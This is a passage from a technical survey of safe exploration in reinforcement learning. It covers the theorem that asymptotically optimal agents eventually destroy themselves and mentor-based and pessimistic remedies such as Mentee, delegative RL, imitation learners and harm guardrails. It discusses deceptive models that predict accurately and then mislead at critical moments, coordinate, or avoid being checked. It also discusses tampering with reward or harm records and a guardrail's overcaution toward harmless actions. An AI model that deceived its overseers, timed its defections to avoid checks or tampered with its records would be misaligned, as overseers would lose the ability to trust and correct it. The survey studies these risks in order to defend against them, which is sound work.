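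## The harm that full exploration does, and Mentee as an alternative

Cohen gave BoMAI a human mentor because he thought an agent that explored for itself would be too dangerous. He and his colleagues formalized this worry in a 2020 paper, revised in 2021. They proved that, under one assumption about the true environment, an agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment will eventually destroy itself if it keeps getting chances to do so.

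Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. Cohen and colleagues compare this with the assumption that noise is Gaussian. An algorithm designed for Gaussian noise often does only slightly worse on real noise, but one designed for reversible mistakes may fail catastrophically when some are irreversible.

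### Why the agent has to try everything

Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and values use the same scale, so a value of 1 means the maximum reward at every step from now on. The theorem's assumption, called No Heaven, is that the agent's value does not approach 1, even along an ever sparser series of moments. Formally, with probability 1,

lim sup V(h) < 1 as the history h grows

The agent may still receive a reward of 1 infinitely often. If it gets 1 on every second step and 0 on the others, its value stays near 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.99.

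Under this assumption, Cohen and colleagues prove the Try Everything lemma, which applies to any computable deterministic policy π, any number of steps m, and any situation that a program can recognise and that recurs infinitely often. With probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will infinitely often follow π for m steps in a row from that situation.

A version of the two-armed example shows why. Suppose an agent tries B ten times, gives up on it, and earns 0.5 per step from A. Consider a second environment that behaves like the true one until the agent takes B for the eleventh time, and gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. The agent never takes B again, so it has the same experiences and behaves the same way in both environments. In the second, its value stays at 0.5 when it could be 1. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal there, but the definition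 requires asymptotic optimality in all computable environments.

The general proof replaces ten with any number n. Let νₙ be the environment that copies the true one until the agent has completed n tries, each following π for m steps from the chosen situation, and then gives the maximum reward forever. This environment is computable because the true environment, π and the test for the situation all are. If the agent stopped after n − 1 tries, it would fall short in νₙ each time it was one step from completing the nth try. Under No Heaven, the shortfall doesn't shrink to zero, because the agent isn't already getting nearly the maximum reward.

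When m is greater than 1, Cohen and colleagues also have to show that the agent keeps coming within one step of completing a try, which they do by induction. The agent takes the first step of π infinitely often, so it has infinitely many chances to take the second. By the same argument, it takes the second step infinitely often too, and so on up to m.

If the true environment contains no such reward, νₙ is an over-reporting model: it fits everything the agent has experienced so far but predicts far too much reward for a further try. The agent can refute νₙ only by completing the nth try, after which νₙ₊₁ fits the data equally well. A Bayes-optimal agent can stop at some point because it gives these models little weight, but asymptotic optimality requires the agent to refute all of them, however improbable they are. If a try can be fatal, this requirement eventually drives the agent into the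 trap.

Exempting actions that have already failed many times would weaken the guarantee. In Leike's example, a path that is closed at first may open later, so trying it again can succeed.

### From trying everything to destruction

Cohen and colleagues call an event accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps getting recognisable chances to cause it. More exactly, some recognisable situation must recur infinitely often, and there must be a computable policy that causes the event with probability above some fixed ε > 0 if the agent follows it from that situation for a fixed number of steps. Otherwise, they say the event becomes inaccessible.

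Their main theorem is that, if the true environment satisfies No Heaven and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then for any event, with probability 1, the event happens or becomes inaccessible. The proof adds one step to the lemma. While the event is accessible, the agent infinitely often follows the policy that could cause it. Each separate attempt has at least an ε chance of causing the event, so the chance that it still hasn't happened tends to zero as the attempts continue. With ε = 0.01, that chance is at most 37% after 100 attempts and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000.

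A weakly asymptotically optimal agent only has to close the gap on average over time, so it can ignore opportunities that become ever rarer. If it can destroy itself only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it has just 20 chances in the first million steps, and declining them all doesn't affect the long-run average. The weak version of the theorem therefore covers only situations that take up a positive share of the agent's time. With probability 1, any event either happens or stops being accessible from such situations.

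Cohen and colleagues apply these results to Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, and add that all three try everything even if the true environment contains a heaven. This is less certain for Thompson sampling, because Leike and colleagues left open whether it is weakly asymptotically optimal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* had already made the informal argument that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap because any of them might contain hidden treasure.

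The theorem holds for any event, including harm to other people, but the paper's title refers to the destruction of the agent. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined. It could mean that all future rewards are zero, but an agent might copy itself to another machine before its original rewards stopped, and some people would say it had survived. To show that a formal definition is possible in principle, they imagine a person reading the agent's history and being asked whether the agent seems to have been destroyed. The agent counts as destroyed if the person would say yes with probability above 0.9.

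"Incapacitated" means the agent's destruction has become inaccessible. An agent that can never again find even a small chance to destroy itself must have lost a great deal of control over its surroundings. Cohen and colleagues compare such an agent to a patient in a mental hospital who isn't allowed a pen. They admit that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which never had the means to destroy itself.

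Designers may want some events to be inaccessible from the start. BoMAI's sealed room is meant to put the outside world beyond the agent's reach during an episode, and if the room worked perfectly, the theorem would not predict any harm outside it. The theorem is a problem for agents that have to be capable of serious harm to do their job, such as an autopilot.

### Why a trapped agent counts as optimal

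Asymptotic optimality compares the agent only with the best policy from its current position. *AIXIjs* points out that every policy therefore counts as optimal once the agent has fallen into an inescapable trap.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the difficulty with an example like Osband and Van Roy's, in which an agent must choose blindly between endless high reward and endless low reward. Plaut and colleagues object to the standard that still counts an agent as successful after it picks the wrong action, because a robotic vehicle can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

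Low regret is a stricter standard than asymptotic optimality because it compares the agent with what it could have earned from the beginning. Researchers already knew that agents designed for low regret in environments without traps fall into traps in environments that have them. Cohen and colleagues consider their result more substantial because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker demand and still leads to destruction.

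### How much the theorem depends on its assumptions

The No Heaven assumption is plausible for most tasks, since few environments would give an agent nearly the maximum reward forever. Cohen and colleagues describe one exception, in which people decide to grant such rewards and design the agent to recognise their decision. The agent could then stop exploring, and its policy would be essentially fixed. The assumption also fails if the agent seizes permanent control of its own reward signal.

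The requirement to succeed in every computable environment matters more. A commenter on Cohen's forum post *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal* objected that people know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, so they can do well without such exhaustive exploration. Cohen replied that people are only "pretty sure" of this, and that more realistic uncertainties still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

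The commenter is right that the theorem may not apply to a smaller model class. The proof requires every νₙ to be in the class, and with only the two models from World 1, a few trials of B are usually enough. But someone has to exclude the other models in advance, and the agent loses its guarantee if the true environment is among them. Nobody knows how to choose a class that is broad enough for the real world but contains no false heavens.

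Another objection is that the theorem describes the infinite limit, and no machine runs forever. Destruction can indeed take a very long time. Suppose an agent tries a dangerous action with probability 1/t at each step t, starting at the second step, and each try has a 1% chance of destroying it. The chance that it has been destroyed is about one in eight after a million steps and reaches one half only after about 2 × 10^30 steps. But if the probability of trying the action falls as 1/√t instead, the agent makes about 2,000 tries in the first million steps, and its chance of surviving them is about two in a billion.

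But the danger and the promised performance both lie in the limit, so anyone who dismisses the danger for that reason has to dismiss the performance too. Until the agent has tried the dangerous actions, it hasn't ruled out the heavens they might lead to. Leike and colleagues note a related tension, since discounting makes an agent care mainly about the near future while asymptotic optimality concerns only the distant future.

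Wei Dai asked under the forum post why the paper's lesson wasn't to use Bayes-optimal agents, which can decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. Cohen answered that almost any policy is Bayes-optimal under some universal prior, so Bayes-optimality alone barely constrains how much an agent will explore. A Bayes-optimal agent isn't forced into every trap, but it won't necessarily strike the right balance between learning and safety. He thought it would do better with "parents" who could guide it to situations where the two conflicted less.

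Cohen and colleagues develop the comparison with children. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings close to ergodic in the ways that matter, so that a child might break an arm but not a neck. By adulthood, the child should have accurate enough beliefs to recognise which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate.

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, agreed in the same discussion that exploring without any safety violations would require a mentor who already knew how to avoid them. But he thought an agent with a good model could safely explore things it was uncertain about, provided it was confident that nothing would go permanently wrong. For example, he tries unfamiliar foods without knowing whether he'll like them because he is confident that they won't poison him. This seems right for ordinary uncertainty, and it would make much exploration safer. It doesn't help when the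 model is wrong about which actions are safe, because the agent's confidence then comes from the error it needs to detect.

### How Mentee decides when to ask

Cohen is blunter in his forum post, where he writes, "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." He would have a person or some trusted entity explore instead. Mentee, the agent Cohen and colleagues propose in the same paper, works this way.

Mentee has no fixed episodes. It plans with its Bayes mixture to maximise discounted reward over its whole horizon, whereas BoMAI plans with its MAP model and only for the current episode. At every step, Mentee either follows its plan or lets the mentor choose the action.

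The probability of asking depends on how much Mentee expects to learn from m steps of mentorship, for every length m. As in BoMAI, the expected information gain V covers both the world and the mentor's policy. An m-step period of mentorship that would have started up to m − 1 steps ago still counts, with the gain Mentee expected at that time. Each length and starting time contributes

1/(m²(m + 1)) × the smaller of 1 and ηV/m

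to the probability of asking, where η plays the same role as in Inq.

This rule is close to Inq's, but Inq plans its own most informative expeditions, while Mentee can learn only from what it expects the mentor to do. Mentee also responds more slowly than Inq to a deceptive model with a lot of weight. In World 1 of the two-armed example, suppose the odds in favour of the deceptive model are 1,000 to 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and η is 1. Mentee correctly predicts that the mentor always takes B, but its own plan always recommends A. On average, it first asks the mentor after about 650 steps, or roughly 600,000 if the odds are a million to 1. The full version of Inq needs about 7 and 50 steps, respectively.

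The difference arises because Inq's cap makes the deceptive model's weight irrelevant for long expeditions. Mentee multiplies the cap by the gain per step, so near-certainty in the deceptive model lowers the probability of exploring at every expedition length. As with BoMAI, uncertainty about what the mentor will do can lead Mentee to ask much sooner.

The mentor doesn't have to perform well, but must be trusted not to cause the harm that exploration might. Cohen and colleagues suggest a pilot for flying, a surgeon for surgery, or an existing AI agent that is safe but mediocre. If the mentor could recognise every dangerous action, Cohen and colleagues would prefer to let the agent act and have the mentor block those actions. They rely on demonstrations instead because a mentor may fail to recognise when an agent begins a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions, even one the mentor would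 never carry out.

### What Mentee guarantees

Cohen and colleagues assume that Mentee's classes contain the true environment and the mentor's true policy, that its prior has finite entropy, and that its effective horizon is bounded. They then prove two results, both with probability 1:

- The probability that Mentee asks the mentor tends to 0.
- In the limit, Mentee's value is at least as high as the mentor's value from the same history.

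The arguments resemble those for Inq and BoMAI. Mentee has only a finite amount to learn, so its requests become less frequent, and its predictions become accurate for both its own policy and the mentor's. Mentee may also outperform the mentor, which cannot be expected of an agent that only imitates.

The proof of the first result allows the requests to fade very slowly. Let ρ be the amount that a newly starting m-step period adds to the probability of asking. The proof shows only that the sum of ρ^(m+1) over all steps is finite in expectation. For m = 6, ρ could therefore fall almost as slowly as t^(−1/7), and at that rate it would take ten million times as many steps for ρ to fall to a tenth of its earlier level. Ebtekar and Cohen have since proved a rate for a related agent. If every mentor the agent considers has enough weight, the number of steps in the first T at which it does clearly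 worse than its best mentor grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε) for any ε > 0.

Mentee avoids the conclusion of the Try Everything lemma because its guarantee is weaker. If the eleventh trial of B would lead to heaven but the mentor never takes B, the mentor misses heaven too, so Mentee can miss it without breaking its guarantee. It therefore doesn't have to refute every false heaven. For the same reason, it may never correct an under-report about an action that neither it nor the mentor takes, and the steering model described as an objection to BoMAI can also survive here if it has enough weight in the mixture.

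Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee is not safe overall. Its exploration is as safe as the mentor, but it could still destroy itself while following its own plan if its models generalise badly. In World 2, for example, Mentee at first keeps taking B, as BoMAI does. If neither model counts irreversible harm in the reward, Mentee runs at least the same 40% risk of that harm.

The guarantee still holds after such a disaster, because the mentor couldn't do better from the same position. Plaut and colleagues therefore group the guarantee with asymptotic optimality, as a standard that measures performance only given the errors the agent has already made.

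A commenter on the forum post asked how to prove anything useful that is weaker than asymptotic optimality. Cohen said there wasn't really a good answer and could suggest only Mentee's result about reward. In the paper, Cohen and colleagues likewise wrote that they knew of no agent that had a stronger guarantee than Mentee's in general computable environments and was exempt from their theorem about destruction.

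### The grid-world with traps

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on 10 × 10 grids with walls, reward dispensers and traps, using the AIXIjs software. The dispensers work as they did in the earlier experiment with Inq, and all are at least five moves from the start. Each cell contains a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that enters one receives a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knows where the traps are and avoids them, but otherwise moves at random.

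The agents also used the same discount factor and six-step planning horizon as in that experiment, but sampled twice as many possible futures. For each cell, they began with equal weight on four possibilities: empty, wall, dispenser and trap. Cohen and colleagues set η to 0.1 for Mentee, so each contribution to the probability of asking was at its maximum when the expected gain was 10 bits per step or more. They reported averages over 20 runs from one random seed and found similar results with several other seeds.

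Mentee earned a higher average reward than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor. The three self-directed explorers kept exploring until they fell into traps. The mentor never fell into one, but it moved randomly and so reached the dispensers inefficiently. Mentee handed control to the mentor on 6.7% of steps (± 2.5 percentage points).

The agents' beliefs help explain this result. An agent with no information about a cell assigns a 25% chance to it being a trap. Over six steps, a trap reduces discounted reward by about 175, or 44 when weighted by that chance, while a dispenser could add at most 6. An agent that plans only for reward therefore has a strong reason to stay out of unknown cells. Inq and BayesExp enter them to gain information, and a Thompson agent enters them when the map it has sampled shows a safe route. If five unknown cells each have a 20% chance of containing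 a trap, the chance that all five are safe is 33%.

Mentee enters most new cells under the mentor's control and can then return to a dispenser by itself. But because it updates its beliefs about the mentor and the grid separately, it can't infer that a cell contains a trap from seeing the mentor always avoid it.

Many of Mentee's requests may have had more to do with uncertainty about the mentor than about the grid. Mentee considered every mentor policy that, in each cell, chooses at random from some set of directions. With 15 possible sets for each of 100 cells, it started with about 391 bits of uncertainty about the mentor, compared with about 200 about the contents of the grid. Cohen and colleagues report that Mentee's probability of asking fell slowly. They also found that their approximate planning method slowed its return to a dispenser after the mentor had led it away.

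The experiment supports the claim that a weak but careful mentor can make exploration much safer, but it hardly tests the remaining danger, which is that Mentee might follow its own plan into a trap that is wrongly marked as a dispenser in its model. Mentee's initial beliefs slightly overstate the frequency of traps, at 25% instead of 20%, so its own plans are cautious, and no model with a large prior weight contains this error. If one did, the mentor's behavior would not correct it, because the mentor avoids that cell. The opposite error, a dispenser marked as a trap, would be easier to correct because the mentor might wander into the cell.

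The comparison also favors Mentee because, of the learning agents, only Mentee can call on a mentor who knows where the traps are. It shows the value of that help more clearly than the value of Mentee's rule for requesting it. Testing the rule would require comparing Mentee with an agent that calls the same mentor equally often but at random times.

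## Asking before acting: delegation, pessimism and disagreement among models

Mentee can still follow its own plan into a trap, because it asks its mentor only when it expects to learn something, and an agent that is nearly certain of a false model expects to learn very little. Several other proposals make the agent check each planned action before taking it. In some, the action passes if the mentor might have taken it, and in others, if none of the agent's leading models rules it out. If the action fails the check, the agent asks for help or does something else. Such checks replace some trials of over-reported actions with questions, which take time but do no harm if the mentor is safe.

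### Delegating actions the mentor might refuse

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, adds a mentor, called an advisor, to Thompson sampling. The agent considers N models, each a Markov decision process with the same finite sets of states and actions. Reward depends only on the state, in a way the agent already knows, so a model can misreport an action's reward only by misstating where the action leads. Each model also includes a policy for the mentor, and that policy must meet two conditions within its own model:

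- The mentor never takes an action that lowers the long-run average reward still attainable, and so never enters a trap.
- In every state, the mentor takes some action that is optimal in the long run with probability greater than ε.

The agent draws a model from its posterior and follows that model's best policy for a fixed number of steps. It discards any model whose weight falls below a threshold η. Before each action, it checks the remaining models, and if any of them predicts that the mentor would never take that action, the agent lets the mentor choose instead. As long as the agent keeps the true model, every action it takes by itself is one the real mentor might have taken, and is therefore safe.

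Suppose that taking B in World 2 of the two-armed example ended all reward forever, and only the true model predicted this. The true model also predicts that the mentor never takes B, while the deceptive model predicts that the mentor takes it one time in ten. At odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of the deceptive model, the agent nearly always draws that model and plans to take B. But because the true model predicts that the mentor would never do so, the agent asks the mentor instead. The mentor takes A, and each answer multiplies the odds by 0.9. After 66 questions the true model is more probable, and neither the agent nor the mentor has taken B. Mentee can't learn about the world from the mentor's choices in this way.

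Asking can also displace under-reports quickly, depending on the mentor. Suppose that in World 1 the mentor always takes B under the true model, but takes A and B equally often under the deceptive one. The agent prefers A, but the mentor would never take A under the true model, so the agent asks at once. The mentor takes B, and if B gives a reward, the odds on the deceptive model fall by a factor of 18. Three such answers displace the deceptive model, whereas ordinary Thompson sampling needs about 1,130 periods. But if the real mentor sometimes took A, the agent could take A without asking, and the wait would be as long as before.

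Kosoy proves the following bound for a sufficiently patient agent whose N models start with equal weights:

regret < C × [N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + |A|) × (t + 1) × (1 − γ)]^(1/4)

Regret here is a share of the maximum possible reward. C is an unspecified constant, |A| is the number of actions, and t reflects the reward lost to recoverable mistakes. The bound tends to zero as γ approaches 1, even in environments with traps, where no agent could guarantee this without help. The number of questions grows only as the fourth root of 1/(1 − γ), because the agent has a limited amount to learn and each question provides at least a minimum amount of information.

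Even if every other factor were 1, the bound would be uninformative until 1/(1 − γ) exceeded N⁶, which is a million steps for 10 models and 10^18 for 1,000. The agent also has to know γ in advance to set its thresholds. The equal weights matter too, because if the true model has a prior weight of 1/1,001, as in the examples above, the agent discards it immediately unless η is smaller than that weight.

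The theorem assumes the reward function is correct. To handle corrupt states, where the recorded reward differs from the intended one, Kosoy rewrites every model so that each corrupt state becomes an inescapable state with zero reward. The same algorithm then avoids corrupt states as it avoids any other trap, without testing them. This works only if the models identify the corrupt states and the mentor stays out of all of them. Kosoy acknowledges that treating corruption as all or nothing is a great simplification.

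Plaut and colleagues describe an agent that doesn't use a list of models. It acts alone in states close to ones it has already asked a mentor about, and asks in unfamiliar ones. In one version it sees the mentor's answers but never its rewards, because in reality people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how probable it was. The aim in that version is for the gap between the mentor's and the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe over a whole run to shrink to zero as the planned length of the run increases. The agent has no world model to deceive it, but with a poor measure of the distance between states it could mistake a dangerous state for a familiar one, which could do similar damage.

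### Planning for the worst of the leading models

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, reverse the optimistic rule. Their agent selects world models in descending order of posterior weight until their combined weight exceeds a chosen share β. It scores each policy by the lowest value any selected model predicts, and follows the policy with the highest score.

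An over-report then has no effect as long as some model in the set makes a lower prediction for the same action. If the true model is in the set, the agent never expects more from a policy than it is worth. But one under-reporting model in the set is enough to make an action look bad.

In the two-armed example, the deceptive model starts with 99.9% of the weight, so the true model enters the set only if β is at least 99.9%. The table compares two values of β, assuming that the mentor always takes the better action, that the agent knows this, and that each trial of B in World 2 has a 10% chance of causing irreversible harm.

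| | β = 0.95 | β = 0.9995 |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the set at the start | deceptive only | both |
| World 2 (over-report): average trials of B | 2.5 | none |
| World 2: chance of harm | 23% | none |
| World 1 (under-report): rewards from B needed before the agent takes B itself | 5 | 7 |

At β = 0.95, the agent at first behaves like the greedy agent in World 2, but it stops sooner. When failures outnumber rewards by two, the deceptive model's share drops to about 92%, so the true model enters the set and B's worst-case value falls to 0.1. The greedy agent stops only when failures outnumber rewards by four, and it runs a 40% risk of harm.

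In World 1, the agent takes A at either setting and depends on the mentor to show it that B is better. To decide whether to ask, it draws one world model and one mentor model from its posterior and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world. It asks the mentor when this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or when its worst-case value is zero. If the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent asks a fifth of the times it draws the true model, so it first asks after about 5,000 steps. If B then gives a reward every time, the agent adopts it after about 5,650 steps and has by then lost roughly 2,260 in expected reward. The stricter setting adds only about ten steps. If the mentor always took A, the agent would never ask about B.

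Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's classes contain the true world model and the mentor's policy, and that real rewards stay above some small positive number. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, the agent's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability of asking tends to zero. They give no rate for either result.

### Hell as a safety device

Their main safety theorem concerns any event that a program can recognise within the computing budget the agent allows its models. Nobody has to specify the event or know that it is dangerous. With at least the following probability, the agent never causes the event for the first time by an action of its own:

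1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the true model's prior weight. The proof uses a second model that makes the same predictions as the true one until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Its weight relative to the true model's is c. No evidence from before the event can separate the two models, so if β is high enough, the second stays in the set and any policy that would cause the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent chooses another policy or, if every policy has a worst-case value of zero, asks the mentor.

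Like the hell environment that traps AIXI under a dogmatic prior, the copy predicts a disaster that the agent never tests. Such a prediction stops AIXI from adopting a better policy, but here it keeps the agent away from a possible catastrophe. Ebtekar and Cohen's 2026 agent also relies on untested predictions of disaster, but it averages over its models instead of taking the worst case.

β must be extremely close to 1. If w is 2^(−100) and the check for the event adds 20 bits to the program, keeping the chance of failure below 1% requires 1 − β to be about 7.5 × 10^(−39). Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor lead for a while, because the theorem then applies with the true model's new, larger weight. But that doesn't change c, so even if the weight rose to one half, 1 − β would have to be about 5 × 10^(−9).

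So much pessimism also makes the agent avoid harmless new events, since the theorem covers every simple event that hasn't happened yet. As β approaches 1, the chance that the agent ever takes an action the mentor would never take tends to zero, so an under-report about such an action goes uncorrected. The theorem also no longer protects against an event once it has happened, even if the mentor caused it.

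The agent can still outperform its mentor by choosing better among the mentor's actions. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 1/2. Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent takes the better action more than half the time in the long run, whatever β is. They also expect a 99% pessimistic agent to outperform people, arguing informally that people very often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% certain.

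### Acting only where the leading models agree

An agent that does not pursue reward can avoid false reward predictions altogether. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that tries only to act as the mentor would. Each of its models is a policy the mentor might be following. A model counts as leading if its posterior weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.

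The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading model assigns to it, and asks with the remaining probability. Suppose one leading model assigns probability 0.8 to the mentor taking A and 0.2 to the mentor taking B, while another assigns 0.5 to each. The imitator then takes A with probability 0.5, takes B with probability 0.2, and asks with probability 0.3.

A deceptive model of the mentor might predict accurately for years and then assign a high probability to a disastrous action. If the true model is also among the leading models, the imitator is no more likely to take that action than the real mentor is. The deceptive model can still make the imitator ask the mentor what to do.

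Cohen and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy is in the class, with prior weight w. The true model then stays among the leading models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, they also show that

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³

Keeping the risk of losing the true model below 1% requires α to be a hundredth of w. For two actions and w = 1/1,001, the right-hand side is then about 5 × 10^19, so the result allows the imitator to ask at each of its first 10^19 steps.

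In the simulation, the imitator asked the mentor for help far less often than the theorem's bound allows. The mentor recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, choosing each of four features with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which allows 531,441 possible mentors. A client quits when the recommendations look at least 100 times more likely under someone else's preferences. Over 32,768 steps, the clients needed about 12,000 recommendations, and the imitator asked the mentor for about 490 of them, or 4%. No client quit in any of 20 runs. With equal prior weights and the simulation's α, the theorem's bound is about 2 × 10^50.

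The simulation shows that the method can be efficient when the possible mentors differ in ordinary ways. It did not include models that imitate the mentor perfectly until a critical moment, which could greatly increase the number of questions.

By a further theorem, events that are extremely unlikely under the mentor stay unlikely under the imitator. The bound on an event's probability under the imitator falls as the event becomes rarer under the mentor, but it falls slowly and is numerically very loose, for the same reason as the bound on questions. The drawback of this kind of safety is that the imitator cannot improve on the mentor by seeking reward.

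### How many questions deceptive models can force

Cohen presented this work in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). The title refers to the danger that a learning process selects a model with goals of its own. Christiano replied with a hard case in which there are N equally likely models of the mentor, only one of them true, and N decisions to make. At every decision, exactly one model disagrees with the rest. In all but one decision, that model is false and its disagreement is a false alarm, but in the remaining one it is the true model, and following the others would be catastrophic. The agent can't tell these cases apart, so it has to ask about every decision, and the number of questions grows as 1/w.

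Cohen agreed, but thought the case unrealistic as a picture of the whole learning process. Most false models would fail together on ordinary data, so the number of questions would at first grow only with the logarithm of 1/w. Once only well-informed deceptive models remained, the number of further questions would depend on their combined weight relative to the true model's. If the mentor's behaviour is deterministic, a single question is enough to expose even a deceptive model with a thousand times the true model's weight, because its first false prediction eliminates it. More questions are needed when there are many such models and they fail at different times.

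Kosoy sketched a rule that makes this precise for deterministic models and two possible answers. Suppose the true model has prior weight at least δ, and the deceptive models together have at most ε. (This ε is unrelated to the one in Kosoy's earlier theorem.) The agent gives an answer if the models predicting it outweigh the others by more than ε, or if no surviving model disagrees. Otherwise it asks. At first, each question removes about half the surviving weight. Once only about ε remains, each question removes at least one model of weight δ or more. The agent therefore asks roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions in total. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.000001, that is about 10,000 questions, nearly all from the second term.

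Christiano accepted that this settled the matter for deterministic mentors and guessed that random behaviour would square the ratio ε/δ. But he thought there was a significant chance of a ratio of 2^100 or more. In a model a trillion bits long, he wouldn't be surprised if the intended version took 100 more bits to specify than a deceptive one. Cohen still expected the true model to be shorter, because a model needs extra code to mislead. Christiano answered that a short program can generate a much longer one and run it, so the part of a deceptive model that computes the truth doesn't have to be simple on its own.

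They also disagreed in the same discussion about when deceptive models would strike. Cohen expected many of them to choose the same few important moments, so that one question would expose them all. Christiano thought capable models would avoid moments when the agent was likely to ask. He argued that if a billion of them competed for opportunities and the agent could ask only a billion questions, some would succeed at moments nearly as valuable as the billionth best. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger suggested that they might all cooperate until the true model dropped out of the leading set. Cohen's theorem rules this out with high probability if α is small enough, though cooperation could still make the agent ask more questions than the mentor would tolerate.

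The dispute is therefore mostly about the prior, and neither side has a way to measure ε/δ for a realistic prior. If the agent asks when its models disagree, a bad ratio leads to an impractical number of questions instead of undetected catastrophes. This is an improvement if the mentor can keep up and waiting is safe. Christiano worried that waiting might not be safe, because many systems might all stop to ask at the same moment.

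Hubinger objected that developers train neural networks by gradient descent, not by exact Bayesian updating. Shah replied that Bayesian updating can represent the training process, which may select a deceptive model in either case. Hubinger accepted the comparison but still expected most of the danger to come from the differences between the two methods. Christiano added that an efficient system would probably run one model most of the time, so comparing many could multiply the computation it needs.

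Cohen and Hutter returned to the subject in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). They examine six arguments that a very capable imitator of humans could cause extinction, including one by Christiano and one by Hubinger and colleagues about deceptive alignment, and explain why they think all six are mistaken.

### Bounding the probability of harm

Reward-seeking agents can use the same kind of leading set to filter their actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that rejects any action whose estimated probability of harm is too high. The paper compares the guardrail's models to a committee of experts whose theories all fit the data. Averaging the experts' estimates can fail if the one correct expert is in the minority, so the guardrail uses the most cautious estimate among the plausible theories.

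Their first theorem assumes that observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and that no two models predict the same distribution. The guardrail multiplies each model's posterior weight by the probability of harm it predicts, and selects the model with the largest product. After enough data, that model's predicted probability of harm is at least as high as the true probability. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. It also doesn't apply to World 1 when the agent always takes A, because both models then predict the same data.

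The second theorem drops both assumptions and uses the set of leading models from the imitation paper. For an accepted chance of failure δ, if α is less than δ times the true model's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest estimate in the set. This holds for every action at every step, including actions nobody has tried, so the agent doesn't have to refute a deceptive model to be protected from it.

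For example, suppose B in World 2 has a 10% chance of causing irreversible harm, but the deceptive model predicts no harm. At odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of the deceptive model, the posterior average chance of harm is about 0.01%, so a guardrail that applied a 1% limit to the average would allow B. For a 5% chance of failure, α must be below about 0.00005. The set then includes the true model, so a guardrail that applies the same limit to the highest estimate, 10%, rejects B before the first trial.

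The guardrail would also reject A if another model in the class wrongly predicted harm from A and had more than about 0.00005 of the weight. The agent would then never collect the evidence that could show A to be harmless. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution first among their open problems and suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. The theorem doesn't require a mentor, but someone must define harm and choose α without knowing the true model's prior weight.

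They tested the guardrails on a bandit with ten arms that explodes when a reward exceeds a threshold, so seeking reward conflicts with safety. Each arm has ten binary features, and the agent has to learn which features add to the reward, out of 1,024 equally weighted possibilities. The results are averages over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps each.

With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so deaths and rewards were both low. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and deaths were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse on both reward and deaths. A guardrail given the true model had almost no deaths when the permitted risk was small. When the permitted risk was 10% per step, even this guardrail often failed, because taking that risk for 25 steps gives a 93% chance of death.

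The results clearly show the guarantee's downside but provide little evidence about its benefit against deceptive models. With equal prior weights, no false model starts with a large advantage over the true one, so the posterior average is already a reasonable guide. The argument for the cautious estimate depends on priors like the one in the example above, where the average fails badly.

A guardrail of this kind also needs a predictor that doesn't try to influence what people do with its estimates. LawZero, an institute with which Bengio is affiliated, addresses this in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The paper attributes the danger to unintended goals, which a system picks up from imitating people or from training that rewards the effects of its answers. Its proposed alternative, Scientist AI, is meant to answer questions honestly without steering events.

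Even an honest predictor must learn about harm from records. Bengio and colleagues compare a model that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when the records show harm. As with BoMAI's two models of reward, accurate records can't distinguish the two, and if the records ever become inaccurate, the data will favour the second model, which is the wrong one. With a small enough α, both models very probably stay in the set until that happens. If the first model counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can then reject the first attempt to tamper.

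## False reward signals and missing true models: errors that exploration does not expose

Trying an action corrects a false prediction only if the agent receives the real reward and has a model that can fit it. Nearly all the guarantees so far assume both conditions.

Suppose that in World 2 of the two-armed example, a faulty sensor reverses every reward from B. B really pays one time in ten, but the agent sees it pay nine times in ten. Even if the agent starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the true figure, five trials of B are enough on average to make the false figure more probable. From then on, the agent takes B and loses 0.4 real reward per step. A greedy agent with the same starting odds would never try B, so it would lose nothing.

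An agent can also go wrong when the rewards it sees are accurate but none of its models can represent them. The table compares these errors with the untested under-report in World 1.

| Error | Example | What trials of B show | Does more exploration help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never tests it | B pays 0.9, but the agent's model predicts 0.1 | The real chance, 0.9 | Yes |
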